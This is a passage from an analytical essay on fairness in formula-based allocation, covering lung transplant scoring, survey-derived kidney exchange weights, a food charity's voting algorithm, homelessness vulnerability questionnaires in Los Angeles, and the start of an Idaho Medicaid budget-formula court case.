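The rate of lung transplants rose 16 per cent in the first year, according to HRSA. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), also finds fewer deaths on the waiting list, though people with type O blood or many antibodies still have worse access. These are before-and-after comparisons, and an HRSA representative later told the lung committee that nobody could credit the improvements to the score alone.

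OPTN made the first correction within seven months, on 27 September 2023, when it changed the rating scale for blood type to give type O candidates a larger advantage. These candidates can normally take lungs only from type O donors, and they compete for those lungs with candidates of other blood types. Type O candidates received more transplants over the next three months. OPTN (2025) was planning further help for them in October 2025, when HRSA reported a different problem.

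In 2024, organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals, allocated about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence, skipping patients on the list. The new score ranks candidates from a wider area, and the lung committee's chair told the Board that the number of hospitals on each list had grown by half (OPTN, 2025). Hospitals get an hour to reply to the first offers and then half an hour for each patient, so one committee member estimated that working through the top 20 could take at least 11 hours. Donor lungs do not keep well, so the organisation has a motive to call a nearby hospital that will accept them.

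The Board wanted a simpler process before it took further action on blood type. The committee simulated three steeper distance scales at several weights. With the scale and weight now in force, median travel fell by about 100 miles, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and children and short candidates seemed likely to lose some access.

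When the committee met on 17 November 2025, skipping had already declined, and 12 members recommended no change while they monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025). The vice-chair then asked which option they would pick if the Board insisted, and nine chose this combination while three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted it as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

OPTN (2026) reported that the emergency change was still pending in February. It took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, and lapses after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent. HRSA (2026) reported no decision in its August update.

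Plans for other organs depend partly on this dispute. OPTN had spent years preparing similar scores for kidneys and livers, but HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a halt to all new work on continuous distribution until the network had dealt with skipping. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, gave limited money and staff time as the main reason. To restart, OPTN would have to submit one plan to fix skipping in lungs and another to monitor the next organ, perhaps hearts. By January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), a working group had drafted proposals, including a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, and officials were reviewing them. HRSA's August update announced no restart, so kidneys and livers remain under their older rules.

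### Four conditions for a fair process

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed accountability for reasonableness in the 1990s, when American insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments and patients questioned the insurers' right to refuse. Daniels and Sabin thought that general principles of justice were too broad to settle such cases, but that people might still accept a decision they disliked if it came from a fair process. Supady, Bode and colleagues (2020) list the framework's four conditions in *Procedural justice and egalitarian principles for rationing decisions in the COVID-19 crisis*, a letter that recommends them for allocating artificial lung support.

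Publicity requires that people can see both the decisions and the reasons for them. OPTN does very well at showing its decisions, since it publishes the formulas, the votes and the simulation results that count against its own policy. It was less consistent during the emergency change. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* records that in February 2026 a patients' charity had to ask when the new weights would start and whether the public could comment. In June a Board member noticed that no new public comments had appeared since 22 May, which OPTN (2026) traced to a fault on the web page.

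The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources, which is close to Binns's test. Reducing delay meets the condition because lungs that spoil help nobody. Stopping organisations from choosing recipients as they please also meets it. HRSA also told the committee that skipping exposed the network to lawsuits, whose costs took money away from patients, and this reason is relevant too, though less directly. The Board also discussed what the vote would mean for restarting work on other organs. A lung patient could reasonably ask why their place on the list should depend on that.

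Relevance also covers evidence, and the Board's evidence was mixed. HRSA pointed out that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score changed allocation most, and little in the West. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, objected that skipping of livers and kidneys had also risen when those organs began to travel further, without any composite score, and that skipping of lungs was back to its earlier level by the time of the vote (ISHLT 2026). The comparison with other organs helps the Board more than the society, because a heavier weight on distance keeps lungs closer to where they were donated. The recent decline in skipping is the stronger objection. A registry representative added that the change could increase skipping if hospitals look for other ways to help short or type O candidates who now rank lower.

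Daniels and Sabin's condition on revision and appeal requires a way to challenge decisions and to improve policies as evidence comes in. A transplant programme can ask a review board for extra points for an unusual patient. The blood-type correction shows that OPTN can also revise the rule itself quickly. But the public could comment on the emergency change only after the new weights were in use, and the comment period ran until 3 July 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation said nearly 350 people had commented through its website alone. The expiry date is still a safeguard, since the Board has to vote again to keep the weights.

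The last condition, enforcement, requires someone to make sure that the other three hold. The lung system did worst on this condition. A public list does little for a patient whom the organisation quietly skips. OPTN's contractor reviews every list that leads to a transplant, and HRSA can order changes, but for at least a year the organisations allocated roughly one lung in seven out of order. The Board responded partly by changing the rule to more closely match what the organisations were already doing.

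Critics of Daniels and Sabin object that a process can meet all four conditions and still produce an unfair rule. Short candidates, most of them women, already get lungs less often than others. A committee could meet the conditions by publishing a rule, giving relevant reasons for it, hearing appeals and enforcing it, even if the rule widened that gap.

Daniels and Sabin reply that the relevance condition limits content as well as procedure, since no fair-minded person would accept contempt for women as a reason. Beyond that limit, they say, people turned to a process because they had no agreed principle for judging an outcome unfair. If someone later finds an argument that persuades the others, they can change the rule under the revision condition.

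This answer is good for extreme cases but weaker for the short candidate. OPTN already accepts the principle behind her complaint, since it gives points for height so that biology does not decide who gets a transplant. She can argue that 4.72 points are too few by that standard, and simulations can show whether she is right. A Board member said that the committee could propose more points for short candidates later, but until it does, her complaint has been heard and not resolved.

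### What the published numbers changed

People still disagree about the weights, but now that the weights are published, they argue about particular numbers. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one anonymous writer wants waiting-list survival to be worth 25 points again and past living donors to get more than 4.7 points.

The numbers also make it easier to separate two disputes between the committee and the Board. The first is whether a heavier weight on distance reduces skipping. This is a factual question, and OPTN plans to compare the months of close scrutiny before 7 May 2026 with the months after it. The answer may take time, because deaths on the lung list are rare enough that a small increase is hard to detect. The second dispute is over how much extra risk of death to accept for a more orderly process. This is a value question, and the committee's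 medical expertise gives it no special authority to settle it. The Board had a better claim to decide because it is elected, though only by members of the network, and most patients have no vote.

Even so, many readers will misidentify the source of the disagreement. The Board took 0.83 points from biological disadvantage and the rest from three other components, but another commenter complains that it took all five from biological disadvantage. Q, the type O candidate in the example, lost 0.28 points for blood type but fell more than five points further behind P on distance, mainly because of the new curve. The published policy includes that curve too, in a table of seven formulas near the end.

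## Kidney priorities learned from public surveys

Researchers can infer how much weight people give to urgency compared with outcome from their choices between patients, instead of asking them directly. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried inferring weights this way for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

A kidney patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. An exchange lets such pairs swap donors, so each patient gets a kidney from someone else's relative. Software searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Most exchanges also use weights to give some patients priority. Freedman and colleagues report that a committee often sets these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way, and they wanted to see whether the weights could come from the public.

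### From 28 choices to eight weights

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three attributes because the next one, dependents, had counts of only 18 and 5. The instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

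They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem, and before diagnosis had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in all.

To turn choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every patient *i* has a score *pᵢ*, and the chance that a randomly chosen respondent prefers *i* to *j* is

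P(*i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the top score can be set at 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
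| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The first weight is more than four times the second, which means that about 81 per cent of people would pick the first patient over the second. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean that anyone thinks saving the first patient is four times as important. If 99 people in 100 thought that one patient had a very slightly stronger claim than another, the model would give that patient 99 times the weight.

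The researchers also never asked respondents whether two patients near the top should come before three near the bottom, so they used the weights only to break ties. Their software first finds the plans with the most transplants, then picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Suppose a type A patient with a type B donor could swap with either of two type B patients who have type A donors. Only one of the two can take part, and the software picks the one with the higher weight.

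The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Without the weights, the rate was about the same for all eight kinds of patient, but with them the software matched patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as patients at the bottom. Almost all of this effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore greatly change these patients' chances.

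The exact size of the weights hardly mattered in the simulation. The researchers tried a second set that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps, from 1 to 0.993, and the results were similar even though the two sets can favor different plans. For example, under the original weights, a plan that treats one patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind scores 1.003, while a plan that treats two patients of the second kind scores 0.472. With equal steps, the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993. In the lung score, a few points could change who came first, whereas here the outcome depends almost entirely on the order of the eight kinds of patient.

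Freedman and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and do not recommend these weights for a real kidney exchange. Some of the same researchers produced much of the later evidence against the method.

### Coin flips and changes of mind

Respondents in the first study had to pick a patient every time. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested how much this requirement matters. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people. One group had to choose a patient from each pair. The other could also flip a coin, and did so in 30 per cent of its answers.

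Neither ignoring the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient gives the same result as making people choose. The group that had to choose gave 83 per cent of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure was 89 per cent if we ignore the flips and 77 per cent if we split them. These differences are evidence against the common assumption among researchers that people who flip a coin see no real difference between the options.

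The option to flip a coin didn't change which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs, but it showed that a majority sometimes wanted neither patient to have priority. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose favoured the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin chose to. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker if they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin. Software trained on the forced choices would always give the lighter drinker priority, even though most of the people who made those choices would have preferred equal chances.

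A larger study tested several explanations for the coin flips. One is that people flip when the overall values they place on giving the kidney to each patient differ by less than some threshold. Another is that they flip when both values are above a threshold, because both patients have strong claims. The first explanation was the best fit for 29 of the 106 people who ever flipped, and the second for 22. A neural network, which does not explain why people flip, was the best fit for another 30.

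The two explanations call for different policies. Someone who sees little difference between two patients may not mind which of them gets the kidney. Someone who flips because both have strong claims may want a lottery, much like the one Elster favours among everyone above a minimum standard. (Researchers have since put such choices to language models, again with a coin-flip option, in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

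People's answers also change from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered often enough to be included, and only five of them never changed an answer. Participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided opinion, and less than 1 per cent of the time on three easy pairs.

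People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. They wavered most when they appeared to value the two patients about equally. Averaging over many people removes some of this noise, but not enough to settle a close contest. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that one patient, who won with 53 per cent of the choices, was really the favourite. They conclude that nobody should base kidney policy on a survey that asks each question only once.

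This problem is small at the top and bottom of Freedman and colleagues' table, where the margins are huge, but it matters more in the middle. The model predicts that about 60 per cent of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when neither has cancer. A kidney exchange that used the table would favour the younger patient in every tie between the two.

### Reasons that a weight cannot record

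For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys, and to explain aloud three choices between patients.

Half the participants used thresholds or something similar. One person considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because with one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought death became more likely. Others said a patient's children mattered only if they were young.

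Many models of moral preferences add a fixed amount for each unit of each attribute. Suppose someone would give a patient 10 points for having children, however many. A model that must add the same amount for every child might assign 5 points each. It would then undervalue the first child and rank a parent of two above a parent of one, though the person ranks them equally. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each of their eight kinds of patient a separate weight. A real exchange would need more than two ages and two levels of drinking, and there would soon be too many kinds of patient for anyone to compare them all.

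In the interviews, participants also gave different reasons for the same choice. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they thought it predicted poor care of the new kidney. Others did so because they thought patients should answer for their past conduct. The first reason depends on a factual premise and the second on a value premise, but both lower the same weight in the survey, so nobody can separate them afterwards. The cancer question has a similar flaw, since respondents had to guess how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. Freedman and colleagues agree that whoever sets real priorities should hear from experts first.

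Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining their choices, and six were unsure of their judgments. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding interviews to surveys, or holding citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy until they reach agreement. Most participants thought AI could help allocate kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

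### A food charity that let models vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), gave people more time to think. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff often picked recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

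The 23 participants were donors, volunteers, and staff of the charity and of the recipient organisations. Each made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, and a computer fitted a model to the answers. Fifteen of them later wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the fitted model. One volunteer noticed that their own choices had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count.

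Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted model to represent them, and five chose their own rules. One of the five, the director of a shelter and food pantry, kept the rules even though they predicted 76 per cent of the director's answers to new questions and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. The director thought a policy should follow from principles and not from a string of individual cases.

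Whenever a kidney becomes available, each person's model ranks every possible recipient, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three options, the rule gives two points to a voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose three voters rank applicants A, B and C from the earlier example. The first voter uses the need-heavy weights, the second uses the benefit-heavy weights and the third uses the waiting-heavy weights.

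| Voter's main concern | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting | C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 | **4** |

C wins because nobody puts C last. But A would win if the voter who cares most about need had more than half of the voting power and the other two shared the rest equally. So the division of voting power is also a value premise. All but one of the charity's participants wanted voting power to depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

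The people who eat the food had no vote, and Lee and colleagues explain that they seldom know how the food reaches them, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that pantry staff could speak for them. Knowing about deliveries helps someone judge how far volunteers should have to drive, but it is much less relevant to whether the poorest neighbourhoods should come first. On that question, the people who depend on the food have at least as good a claim to be heard as a grocery manager.

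In tests on past donations, the algorithm spread food more equitably than the charity's staff had, without reducing efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. The software shows staff the top 12 organisations and how each group of voters ranked them. A staff member then makes the final choice.

### From "most people prefer it" to "it is justified"

Stone and Mittelstadt explain why a kidney exchange that used survey weights would need to tell a disappointed patient more than that most people agree with the weights. They distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which depends on how far people believe an institution is entitled to its power, from normative legitimacy, which requires that it really is entitled. Lee and colleagues conflate the two. They adopt the sociologist Max Weber's account, which is about belief, but then add that a policy is legitimate when people have good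 reason to support it, which is a much stronger condition.

When the public believes an institution is entitled to act, it often is, but the public also thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep the details private. Public opinion is still a rough guide, and it can force an institution to change, as campaigns against sweatshops did.

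The kidney survey does not even show that people would approve of the resulting policy. Respondents chose between two fictional patients, and nobody asked them whether an exchange should rank real patients by adding up such choices. The coin flips suggest that many would have said no in close cases.

People's preferences may also be prejudiced. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, especially economic status. Freedman and colleagues tried to prevent this by first asking which attributes should count, and most respondents rejected race, but this safeguard also depends on public opinion. More people supported than opposed counting contribution to society (7 to 3) and criminal record (9 to 4). Both dropped out because few people thought of them. The researchers suggest that far more people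 might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly, so a survey that listed more attributes could have brought back something close to the Seattle standard.

Survey results show only how many people favor a priority, whereas Binns's test requires a reason for it. A kidney exchange could tell a 70-year-old that a younger patient will probably gain more years from the kidney. The 70-year-old may think that this should count for less, but can see why it counts. A heavy drinker could likewise accept that alcohol matters if it shortens the life of a transplant, and could ask for the evidence. But if respondents gave drinkers lower priority to punish them, even a large majority does not make that reason acceptable to someone who reasonably rejects punishment as a purpose of medicine.

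When reasons of the right kind support several rankings, counting preferences is a sensible way to choose one, but it matters who takes part. Democratic authorisation would require the people bound by the ranking to have equal influence over it. The 289 respondents were strangers who were each paid a dollar and had no responsibility to any kidney patient.

Defenders can reply that these methods at least give affected people a say. Das thinks the methods could make allocation more participatory and more widely accepted. Anyone can also check the survey's questions and redo its calculations, whereas the usual alternative is a committee that sets weights without explaining them. The reply is fairly convincing for the food charity, where most participants would have to live with the result and had time to reconsider their views. It would also apply to kidneys if exchanges consulted patients,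 donors and hospital staff, as Freedman and colleagues recommend.

Even then, taking part in the survey does little to protect a small group that most people rank last. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of skin cancer could have joined the survey and chosen the patient most like them every time, and that patient would still have lost more than nine comparisons in ten. To protect such patients, an exchange would have to decide before the survey which attributes may count and why, and let patients challenge those reasons afterwards.

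## Scoring homeless people for housing

The rule that American homelessness agencies follow is meant to put the worst-off first, unlike a ranking built from public surveys. Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and offer housing to the most vulnerable. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), a three-year study of the Los Angeles system, describes how this requirement made one short questionnaire a national standard.

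The scarcest good in the system is permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with intensive support and no end date. A cheaper alternative, rapid re-housing, helps with rent for a limited time.

### Seventeen points

The questionnaire is the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. Part of it comes from a campaign that ranked homeless people by their risk of early death. The second version, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), usually takes less than seven minutes, and the interviewer needs no special training.

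| Part | Points | What earns them (one point each) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outdoors; a year or more of homelessness, or four episodes in three years |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with hospitals, crisis services or police in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky behaviour |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic needs such as washing; homelessness after a relationship broke down |
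| Wellness | 6 | Physical illness; drink or drugs; mental illness; all three of these together; misuse of medication; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma |

On the questionnaire, a pregnant woman with liver disease gets one point for physical health, the same as a man whose only problem in that category is that he avoids getting help when he feels ill. OrgCode, a consultancy, designed the questionnaire using published research and input from hundreds of people who had been homeless, but according to the CESTTRR team, it never went through rigorous psychometric testing.

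A score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid re-housing, and 8 or more to an assessment for supportive housing. The developers meant the score to show who should get a longer assessment first, but some communities seem to have used it to rank people for housing directly. In Los Angeles, more than 60 per cent of those assessed reached the top band, but only 12 per cent of all respondents got supportive housing within two years, so someone still had to choose among the people in that band.

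### What the audits found

The CESTTRR team summarises several earlier audits, including a study of 1,495 adults in a Midwestern region by Brown and colleagues (2018). Among people assessed more than once, scores agreed poorly between interviewers and between occasions. People with higher scores returned to homelessness services somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

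Wilkey and colleagues (2019) compared scores by race in four regions in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. They found that people of colour were 32 per cent less likely than White people to get a high score. The groups might differ in how vulnerable they are, so the gap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

The Los Angeles researchers avoided this problem by checking whether people who later came to harm had scored higher than those who did not. They linked 71,747 questionnaires from 2015 to 2018 to county records and looked for emergency or inpatient hospital visits, mental health crises, jail bookings or probation, diagnoses of a substance use disorder, and deaths over the next two years. If we pick at random one person who had such an event and one who did not, the chance that the first had the higher score (a measure called the AUC) was only 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

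To measure racial bias, the researchers used the predicted probability of harm, *p*, and averaged the shortfall among people who did come to harm:

E[1 − *p* | harm occurred].

A high value means the questionnaire rated many people as low risk who were in fact at high risk. The value was 54 per cent for White people, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. So a Black person who later ended up in hospital or jail tended to rank below a White person with the same outcome.

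OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT, according to *Working with the VI-SPDAT*, a guide from the software supplier Bitfocus. Communities could keep their own copies, and some did. Bitfocus's *Spanish Forms & Manuals* shows that Santa Clara County, California, still offers forms it updated in June 2025.

### The replacement in Los Angeles

The CESTTRR team fitted new point values to the old answers. The best statistical model needed only nine questions. Officials and a community advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, thought that was too few, so they restored others they considered important, bringing the total to 19. The same people had helped choose which events counted as harm.

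When the researchers aimed only for accuracy, the AUC rose to 0.64. They accepted 0.60 to shrink the racial gaps to under one point. A model with about 100 facts on each person, including past contact with county health, benefits and justice agencies, reached 0.83, but a caseworker could not calculate its score by hand.

The new tool has a maximum score of 26, and most answers earn one point. The largest award, five points, is for being detained by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months. This is probably largely because jail bookings are among the harms the tool is meant to predict, and people jailed recently are presumably more likely to be jailed again. If the board had counted only deaths and hospital stays, a recent detention might have earned fewer points. County records also miss people who suffer out of sight, much as cost records missed patients who rarely saw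 a doctor. A woman who avoids hospitals and police because she is hiding from a violent partner may not appear in those records.

The team recommended flagging people who scored 17 or more as a priority for supportive housing. About 5 per cent of people in the old data would have reached that score. The team stressed that a risk score is not an allocation rule, and that nobody should become ineligible for scoring below 17.

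By April 2026 the county was training staff to use a 19-item tool for adults in place of the VI-SPDAT. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) describes the tool's purpose as assessing vulnerability to adverse events. Control of the wider system is less settled. On 11 June, HUD announced that it was suspending all funding to the city-county agency LAHSA and to the regional body that oversees homelessness funding. In October, the regional body's members voted to move data management from LAHSA to the county, according to *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026).

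A day later, the city announced a tentative deal to control who gets the housing it pays for. According to Newsroom America's *LA to Take Control of Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026), agencies offer 91 per cent of the homes for homeless people in the city to households from across the county, with no preference for people already in the city. Mayor Karen Bass wants to change that. A preference for local people would be another value premise, and it could put a man who sleeps in Compton behind a healthier man who sleeps in Los Angeles, regardless of their scores.

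### Points for disclosing trauma

The last scored question of the VI-SPDAT asks whether abuse or another trauma caused the person's current homelessness. Only a yes earns the point, so someone who refuses to discuss it with a stranger scores the same as someone who has nothing to disclose. In a 2020 survey of 45 staff at 18 Los Angeles agencies, more than two-thirds said that the sensitivity of the questions was a serious challenge. Even among women who said that trauma or abuse had made them homeless, White women regularly scored higher than Black women (Cronley 2020).

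Interviewers tell people that there is no preferred answer. This is misleading, because admitting to a problem usually raises a person's score. People who don't know this may hide drug use to look like good tenants and lose points, while those who do know have a reason to exaggerate. Brown and colleagues suspected that some staff misreported scores to get their clients housed. Das mentions reports of false answers in Los Angeles and describes research showing that audits after the fact can give people an incentive to tell the truth. An audit could confirm a hospital stay, but it could hardly confirm childhood abuse without asking the person to prove it.

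The new Los Angeles tool drops the trauma question, though it still asks about coercion, self-harm and the use of crisis services. Interviewers offer a pause after difficult questions and ask whether the client would prefer someone of their own race, gender or sexual orientation. In a pilot, 98 per cent of the 49 clients were comfortable with the process. But the researchers set the threshold of 17 using answers to the old questions. If people feel safer and say yes more often, their scores will rise even if their circumstances are the same.

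One question on the new tool asks people who have lost housing through drink or drugs whether their use will make it hard to stay housed. Answering yes earns two points because it predicts harm. If the rule favoured people who would keep a home, the same answer could prevent them from getting one.

### Housing for those it helps most

In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), Kube, Das and Fowler worked out what such a rule would do in St. Louis. They used the homelessness system's records from 2007 to 2014 to predict each household's chance of returning to homelessness under the service it had received and under each of the others. They made these predictions with Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They then reassigned households to minimise the expected number of returns, without adding any places.

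The predicted gain was substantial, but a significant fraction of households were more likely to return under their new service than under their original one. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) found the same trade-off in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) cites the people who lose out as a reason to leave the final decision with humans.

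In this invented example, three households compete for one supportive home and one short-term rent subsidy. The figures are each household's chances of becoming homeless again within two years.

| Household | No help | Rent subsidy | Supportive home |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| K | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| L | 50% | 20% | 15% |

If the most vulnerable household comes first, J gets the home, K gets the subsidy and L gets nothing. The expected number of returns is then 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.80. The lowest possible number is 1.30, when K gets the home, L gets the subsidy and J gets nothing. Both assignments use the same predictions. Someone who prefers the first must think that the second's 15-percentage-point increase in J's risk of return matters more than its combined 65-point reduction in K's and L's risks.

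The CESTTRR team tried a similar approach on Los Angeles data. In simulation, its rule raised the share of people who did not return to homelessness by at least 1.9 percentage points, or several hundred people. Requiring that minority groups get places, or good outcomes, at least as often as White people reduced the gain by at most 0.01 points. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) studies the same problem and reports a 5.16 per cent improvement in exits from homelessness.

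The Los Angeles simulation provides weaker evidence than the audit of the VI-SPDAT, because the audit compared scores with what happened to people, while the simulation relied on estimates of what would have happened under its rule. If those estimates are wrong about whom supportive housing helps, some of the gain may not be real. The outcome measure is also crude. The team counted a person as a success if the local database showed no new shelter stay or street outreach, so someone who died or moved to another state would count as a success.

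### What people choose

In experiments reported in Kube's *Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2022), members of the public decided which of two homeless households should get more intensive help. When they saw vulnerability or outcomes as numbers, most consistently favoured either the more vulnerable household or the best outcome. But people who had earlier seen predictions of outcomes switched from favouring the vulnerable to favouring the best outcome about a third of the time. Showing predictions of risk alongside a description of each household led people who favoured the vulnerable to choose the more vulnerable household more often, and people who favoured outcomes to choose it less often.

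More information therefore made the two groups diverge. This also means that whoever designs a caseworker's screen can influence which premise the caseworker adopts without stating one.

There is more evidence about what professionals do than about which value premise they hold. In Los Angeles, 14 per cent of people who entered supportive housing in 2019–20 had no VI-SPDAT score, and another 5 per cent had scored below 8. Black people made up 51 per cent of those housed between 2016 and 2018, a larger share than any cut-off on the old score would have produced. Staff were clearly using other information, though the records do not show what it was. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), an interview study with Los Angeles policymakers, found that they were open to an AI tool that worked alongside human decision-makers but had not agreed on its design.

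### How far data could settle it

The best argument for putting J first is that J has nowhere else to go. Without help, L has an even chance of staying housed, while J will almost certainly be back on the street, where the risk of early death is high. A rule based only on gains would also pass over people because existing services work badly for them. Someone with a severe mental illness could be denied a home because nobody had built a suitable programme for that illness. And if landlords and employers discriminate against a group, its members may gain less from a rent subsidy and so get lower priority under the rule because of that discrimination.

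Defenders of expected benefit can answer that K and L are homeless too, and that K could have kept a home that would fail to keep J housed at least two times in three. K's return also lengthens the queue J is in. Das cites research on measuring how much total welfare is lost under a priority rule, which found that the loss is often smaller when the people who would gain the most come first than when the most vulnerable do.

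Part of this dispute is about facts. If supportive housing would bring J's chance of returning to homelessness below 40 per cent, the rule that minimises returns would also give J the home. The evidence on such effects is poor, because caseworkers chose who got which service, and their reasons are mostly missing from the data. Researchers who match refugees to cities have learned from past random assignment. Los Angeles could do something similar by drawing lots among people whose questionnaire scores are nearly equal. After two years, it would know much more about whom each kind of housing helps.

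Better measures of harm could narrow the gap further. The table counts a return to a shelter the same for J as for L, but if J is far more likely to die outdoors, counting deaths might favour J even on the benefit premise. But whether to count deaths or returns is a value choice, and so is how much more a percentage point should count for someone in J's position. Both premises pass Binns's test, since J and K can each see the point of helping the other.

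The Los Angeles advisory board helped decide what counts as harm and how to ask about it, which let it refine the measure of vulnerability. But it could not decide whether vulnerability was the right thing to measure, because HUD required that the most vulnerable people come first.

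## Courts that required formulas to be disclosed or explained

Members of the Los Angeles advisory board could argue about the homelessness score because they could read its questions and point values. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities had to sue before the state would show them how it calculated their care budgets.

These adults qualify for a place in an institution but have chosen to live at home or elsewhere in the community. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for their support up to an annual limit that the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets for each person. The department changed its formula in July 2011, and many people's limits fell. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the department's notices gave the new limit without explaining the decrease. A lawyer for the recipients recalls on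 the ACLU's website that when they asked how the department had calculated the amounts, it said this was a trade secret.

### A constant and a list of dollar amounts

The formula was a short sum. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) describes how an assessor visited each person, filled in a six-page form about their needs and typed the answers into a computer. A spreadsheet then started from a fixed amount, called the constant, and added or subtracted dollars for each answer:

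budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

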